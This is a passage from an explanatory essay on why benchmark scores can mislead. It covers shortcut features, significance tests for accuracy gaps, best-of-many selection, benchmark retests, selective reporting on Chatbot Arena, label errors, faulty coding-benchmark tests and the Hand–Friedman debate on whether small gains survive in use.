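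A team cannot estimate $s$ from a benchmark drawn from the same source as the training data. It needs outside data, such as the Indiana data Zech and colleagues used, or knowledge of how the data were produced.

### Deleting a shortcut can make predictions worse

Deleting a shortcut from the data because it is likely to fail often can reduce accuracy. In 2021, Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang showed that this can happen because of how a model fills the gaps in a limited sample.

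Suppose an outcome is always $z_1+z_2$, where the two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The data also contain a shortcut that equals $z_1+\tfrac12z_2$ but has no influence on the outcome. The only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, a shortcut value of 1 and an outcome of 1. Among the weights that fit this example, the learner picks those with the smallest sum of squares, as in the earlier three-feature example.

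With the shortcut, the weights are $\tfrac12$ for $z_1$, 0 for $z_2$ and $\tfrac12$ for the shortcut. The prediction for a new case is then $z_1+\tfrac14z_2$, with an average squared error of 0.56. Without the shortcut, the prediction is $z_1$ and the error is 1. The training example contains no information about the effect of $z_2$, but the shortcut happens to supply some.

The shortcut is still a risk, because if it varied independently of the real features in new data, the error of the model that uses it would rise to 1.56. On a mixture of normal and changed cases, that model has the lower error as long as the shortcut fails in fewer than 44% of them. A second, different training example would reveal the effect of $z_2$ and reduce the error without the shortcut to zero. Deleting the shortcut would then not increase the error, so the accuracy lost by deleting it here is due to the shortage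 of data.

Khani and Liang found similar drops in accuracy in neural networks that classified celebrity photographs and detected toxic comments. They also showed that removing one spurious feature can make a model depend more on another. Robust self-training could remove a spurious feature without reducing overall accuracy.

### Robust networks on new tasks

A model with a lower benchmark score can also perform better on other data. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues compared robust and ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. The robust ones were less accurate on ImageNet but often did better after further training on other image collections. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that robust patterns, unlike most fragile ones, stay useful when the training method changes.

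The robust network's lower ImageNet score is therefore misleading for someone who wants a starting point for other tasks. It still reflects a real loss for someone who wants to sort ImageNet pictures, because the further training is for a new task and doesn't improve accuracy on the original one. The benefit also depends on how robust the first round of training makes the network. Salman and colleagues found that the best amount of robustness varied from one collection to another, so a team would need to try several robust networks on its own data before choosing one over an ordinary network.

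## Benchmark gains that come from chance, repeated testing and wrong labels

An interpretable or robust model can appear less accurate than a rival that predicts new cases no better. The test sample or errors in its labels may happen to favor the rival, or the rival's reported score may be the best of many. A shortcut, by contrast, does make a model more accurate on the benchmark, even if the advantage doesn't carry over to other data.

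### When a one-point gap means something

Suppose two models score 90% and 91% on 1,000 test cases each. The 90% score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap if the models were tested on separate sets of cases.

When both models face the same cases, those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Let $b$ be the number that only the second model gets right and $c$ the number that only the first gets right. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses

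$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the models disagree on 50 cases and the split is 30 to 20, $z$ is $10/\sqrt{50}=1.41$, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. But if they disagree on only 20 cases, split 15 to 5, the same one-point gap gives $z=2.24$, which is significant. The two accuracy scores are therefore not enough to judge whether a gap is likely to be real.

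Two models can differ in accuracy even when the measured gap between them is not significant. In the first case, the 95% range for the true difference runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the lower-scoring model could still be more than two points worse. A study that finds "no significant loss" from interpretability on a small test set may have had too few test cases to detect a loss. With the same rate of disagreement between the models, a one-point gap needs about 1,900 test cases to be significant.

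The paired test compares two trained models, but researchers usually want to compare two training methods. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its examples in a random order, so training it again gives a slightly different accuracy. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each method, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.7 points, which is the sampling error from the 50 disagreements, to 1.0. Measuring this variation requires repeated training runs. For RAAT, the robust training method from 2026, the variation was about as large as the reported gain.

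### Choosing the best of many scores

Chance matters more when a team tries many models and reports the highest score. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors on a 1,000-case test are independent. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 1.8 points too high.

When models share a test set, the chance errors in their scores are correlated. If the set has unusually many easy cases, all 20 scores rise together. Only the part of the error that differs between models can affect which one scores highest. If every pair of models disagrees on 50 cases, that part has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for each model.

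| Equally good models tried | Best score too high by, independent errors | Best score too high by, 50 disagreements per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |

Suppose a team tries 20 settings of an opaque model and one of a readable model, and all 21 are equally accurate. If the team reports the best of the 20 test scores, the opaque model will appear to lead by nearly a point by chance. The team can avoid this by choosing the setting on separate validation data and using the test set once.

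Trying more settings can also find an opaque model that really is better, but some of its lead may disappear once the team tunes the readable model as carefully. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that researchers know best how to get good results from their own method, and that a method's inventors often run the comparisons that include it. Hoadley, the credit-scoring expert who had disputed Breiman's view, described a related problem he called the "ping-pong theorem", in which either side can beat the other's best result after seeing it.

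Rudin recalls that papers used to be full of tables of tiny improvements, which everyone found a bit suspect. She suspects that some researchers prepared the data differently for some methods, or repeated an experiment until they got the result they wanted. Friedman (2006) writes in *Comment* that he tends to ignore the top-ranked method in such studies and look at how the others rank, because the researchers probably had less skill with those and less interest in their success.

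### New test sets for old benchmarks

Thousands of researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets, so the scores might be specific to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets. They drew 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them.

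| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the order hardly changed. To separate the possible causes, let $\hat R$ be the error measured on a test set and $R$ the error on the source from which the set came, where $D$ is the old source and $D'$ the new one. Then

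$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{new}}-R_{D'})}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{(R_{D'}-R_D)}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(R_D-\hat R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{reuse of the old test set}}$$

With 10,000 images, chance explains at most about one point of the drop. To tell the other two causes apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models were developed after more years of tuning on the same test set, so they should have lost more accuracy if reuse had caused the drop, but they lost less. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet.

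This is strong evidence that the progress on these benchmarks was mostly real. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a weaker effect from reusing the test set, because reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. They suggest that overfitting may have stayed small because the networks are similar, and many of them do make the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. When models share mistakes, their scores differ less by chance, so picking the best scorer inflates the result less, as in the example with 20 models.

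Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Paid workers had judged whether each picture showed its class, and the sets differed in the average share of workers who said it did. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set when this share averaged 93%, and about 12 points lower when it averaged 73%. The share for the original images averaged 71%, so this measure of difficulty doesn't explain why the 73% set was so much harder than the original.

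The accuracy lost to robustness is also unlikely to be an artefact of the old test set. Recht and colleagues included an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and its score on the new images was almost exactly what their straight-line formula predicted from its old score. Its resistance to small pixel changes therefore gave it no advantage on new photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues reported standard accuracies of 95.2% and 87.3%, for which the formula predicts about 88% and 75% on the new images, so the gap would grow from 8 points to 13.

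A language model's training text may also contain the test questions and answers. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new primary-school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of this.

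### Selective reporting on a chatbot leaderboard

Reuse is more harmful when developers can hide their failed attempts. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks them to vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference $d$ between their scores:

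$$\Pr(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 17 points corresponds to winning 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points to winning 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a leaderboard and published only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To see how much such testing can gain, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

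Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap. Arena is right that the two scores don't differ significantly. Each had a margin of about 20 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance. With margins of this size, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

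The two sides disagree about how large this benefit is in practice. The simulation by Singh and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates that a developer gains around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. This figure is lower than 22 largely because more votes mean smaller errors.

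Arena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues tested this more realistic case with two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap is probably real, but the higher-scoring version may only be better at the kinds of questions and answers that Arena's voters like. In a separate experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena notes that this test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to its own rankings.

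The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply did not address the practice of publishing only the best of many scores. Arena has since said that if a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes after its release. This reduces the effect of luck without requiring developers to reveal their other scores. Singh and colleagues want every score published, which would let readers judge how much selection took place.

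### Wrong labels in the answer key

Random labelling mistakes shrink the gap between two models without changing which one is better, as the formula for noisy error showed. But labelling mistakes often follow a pattern. If people who label pictures often confuse two kinds of dog, a flexible model can learn the same mistake and score higher on the test as a result.

Suppose a test has 1,000 images, 30 of which have the wrong label.

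| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 970 images with the right label | 875 | 880 |
| Predicts the wrong label given for the other 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Predicts the true class of those 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Score with the original labels | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Score with corrected labels | 88.0% | 90.0% |

The small model appears to be one point worse but is really two points better.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular data sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged cases where a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and five paid workers then checked each flagged case (or a sample of them in the two largest sets). On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share was 0.15% for the MNIST digits, about 6% for ImageNet and 10% for a collection of quick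 drawings. Experts also checked ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, so the true figure for ImageNet may be closer to 20%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set. The ranking reversed only on the mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a better label. On these images, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th when the labels were corrected, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

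They infer that small models may be the better choice where labels are poor. But part of the reversal may come from how they found the errors. For ImageNet, the algorithm proposed new labels using ResNet-50's predictions, and those that workers accepted became the corrected labels. This favours networks that predict like ResNet-50, possibly including ResNet-18, which has a similar design. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. A fairer test would have people label a random sample of images without suggestions from a model.

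Wrong labels can also lead to bad decisions even when they don't affect accuracy. Hand shows that random errors pull estimated probabilities towards one half. If 5% of each group have the wrong label, borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying will appear to have an 86% chance. A bank that lends only above 90% will then refuse everyone whose true chance is below about 94%. The errors don't change which outcome is more likely for each borrower, so a model's share of correct yes-or-no predictions can stay the same while the bank turns away good customers.

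### Faulty tests of coding ability

Programming benchmarks often grade answers with tests instead of labels, but the tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug from an open-source project and runs tests on its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If the tests rejected a perfect programmer's repairs on all of these tasks, that programmer would score only about 84%.

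OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair for some tasks, presumably because the repairs were in the training data. Memorized repairs are especially useful on faulty tasks, where the tests may accept the original repair but reject other correct ones. A model that had seen more of the benchmark could therefore outscore a model that is better at programming. The audit covered tasks that were difficult for models, so faulty tests are probably less common among the remaining tasks.

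OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80% on 731 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 57-point rise is far too large to be chance. But small gaps between today's top models could easily come from chance or from a few faulty tasks. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark too, with an automated procedure that searches failed attempts for signs of a faulty task.

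### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Even with correct labels and plenty of data, the model that predicts best may not work like the system it describes. This matters to scientists who use neural networks as theories of human vision and treat accurate predictions of people's choices as evidence for a network. They often adjust each network's internal signals to fit the human data before comparing the networks.

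This adjustment can hide differences between theories. Suppose one theory holds that people compare rectangles by width and height, and another that they compare them by the sum and difference of the two. Without the adjustment, neither theory exactly fits someone who judges rectangles by width alone. But if we can weight and recombine each theory's two numbers, we can recover the width from either pair, and both theories predict this person's choices perfectly. We then cannot tell from the data which pair of numbers the person uses.

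Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is with 20 vision networks. They used 4.5 million judgements in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. Their test had four steps:

1. They adjusted each network to fit the human choices.
2. They picked one adjusted network as the "true" model and generated artificial choices from it, with as much randomness as people show.
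3. They fitted all 20 original networks to these artificial choices from scratch.
4. They checked whether the true model predicted new choices best.

The network that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help, so the problem was not just that some networks were more flexible than others.

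When Avitan and Golan allowed more adjustment, the networks predicted human choices more accurately but were harder to tell apart. Networks that had to change most to fit the human data were the hardest to identify, because the adjustment removed much of what made them distinctive.

Their experiment covers a single task, and identifying the right model is harder in reality, where none of the 20 networks is the true model of human vision. The experiment supports Breiman's point that a good fit does not establish how the data arose. Even a readable model, such as a short tree that predicts as well as an opaque model, may give a false account of the causes. For someone who only needs predictions, however, identifying the wrong model does no harm as long as conditions stay the same.

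### Whether small gains survive in use

Hand argued that complex classifiers tend to lose their advantage when conditions change, as they often do. He first argued that simple models already achieve most of the possible improvement. On ten randomly chosen data sets, he compared the best published result with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with a weighted sum. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class.

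He then argued that the remaining gain depends on fine details of the data, which are less likely to last than the broad pattern. He tested this on customers who took out two-year loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear model and a decision tree on 2,500 early customers, then applied both to later ones in order. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. A bank must wait two years to learn which of its first customers repaid, and by then it would already have reached that point, so the tree would have lost much of its advantage before anyone could use it.

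The training data can differ from future cases in other ways. A bank learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. It may also change its definition of default from three missed payments to four. Hand concludes that a small gain in the laboratory is seldom worth pursuing unless the people using the model know how such changes will affect it.

Friedman accepted most of these premises but not the conclusion. In more than half of Hand's ten examples, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one. On one data set about image regions, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement but made almost six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%). Friedman wrote that if a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much. Hand's comparison favours the best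 method, because that method was picked for having the lowest error among many published results, and some of its lead may be luck.

Friedman also doubted that older methods are safer when conditions change. Most modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data, so an analyst who expects change can make them fit as loosely as a simple model. Choosing the setting is difficult because cross-validation tests a model on data from the same period, which usually leads to too close a fit.

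Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed about the postcodes but thought that such data change little over time. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave further evidence that simple rules do well, but also pointed out an exception to Hand's argument. When the only uncertainty is how common each class will be and how serious each kind of mistake is, analysts can compare two classifiers across all the possibilities and may still find that one is better.

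Later evidence contradicts Hand most clearly on images. He wrote that data which simple models cannot separate are "exceedingly rare in real life". The best ImageNet network led Fisher vectors by 48 percentage points on both the original test set and the new one. On CIFAR-10, the best network's lead over random features grew from 13 points to 22. The network's error rate rose by a larger factor, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features rose from 14.4% to 26.9%. The complex model therefore held up better when the change is measured in percentage points but worse when it is measured as a ratio, and Hand and Friedman disagreed over the same choice of measure.

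Hand's argument has held up better for noisy tabular data, such as the New York grid records and the FICO credit data, where complex methods did no better than simple ones. But Hoadley's larger credit model kept its lead over a simpler scorecard for three years, so small gains do not always fade, even in lending. Hand's test used one bank and a single decision tree, whose predictions can change a lot with a different training sample. A forest of many trees might have kept more of its lead.

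The newest tabular foundation models beat boosted trees by about two points, which is the kind of gain Hand distrusted. A test set drawn at random from the same period as the training data can't show whether that lead will last. A lender could check by training both kinds of model on old loans and comparing them on loans made several years later, as Koklev did for monotonicity rules.
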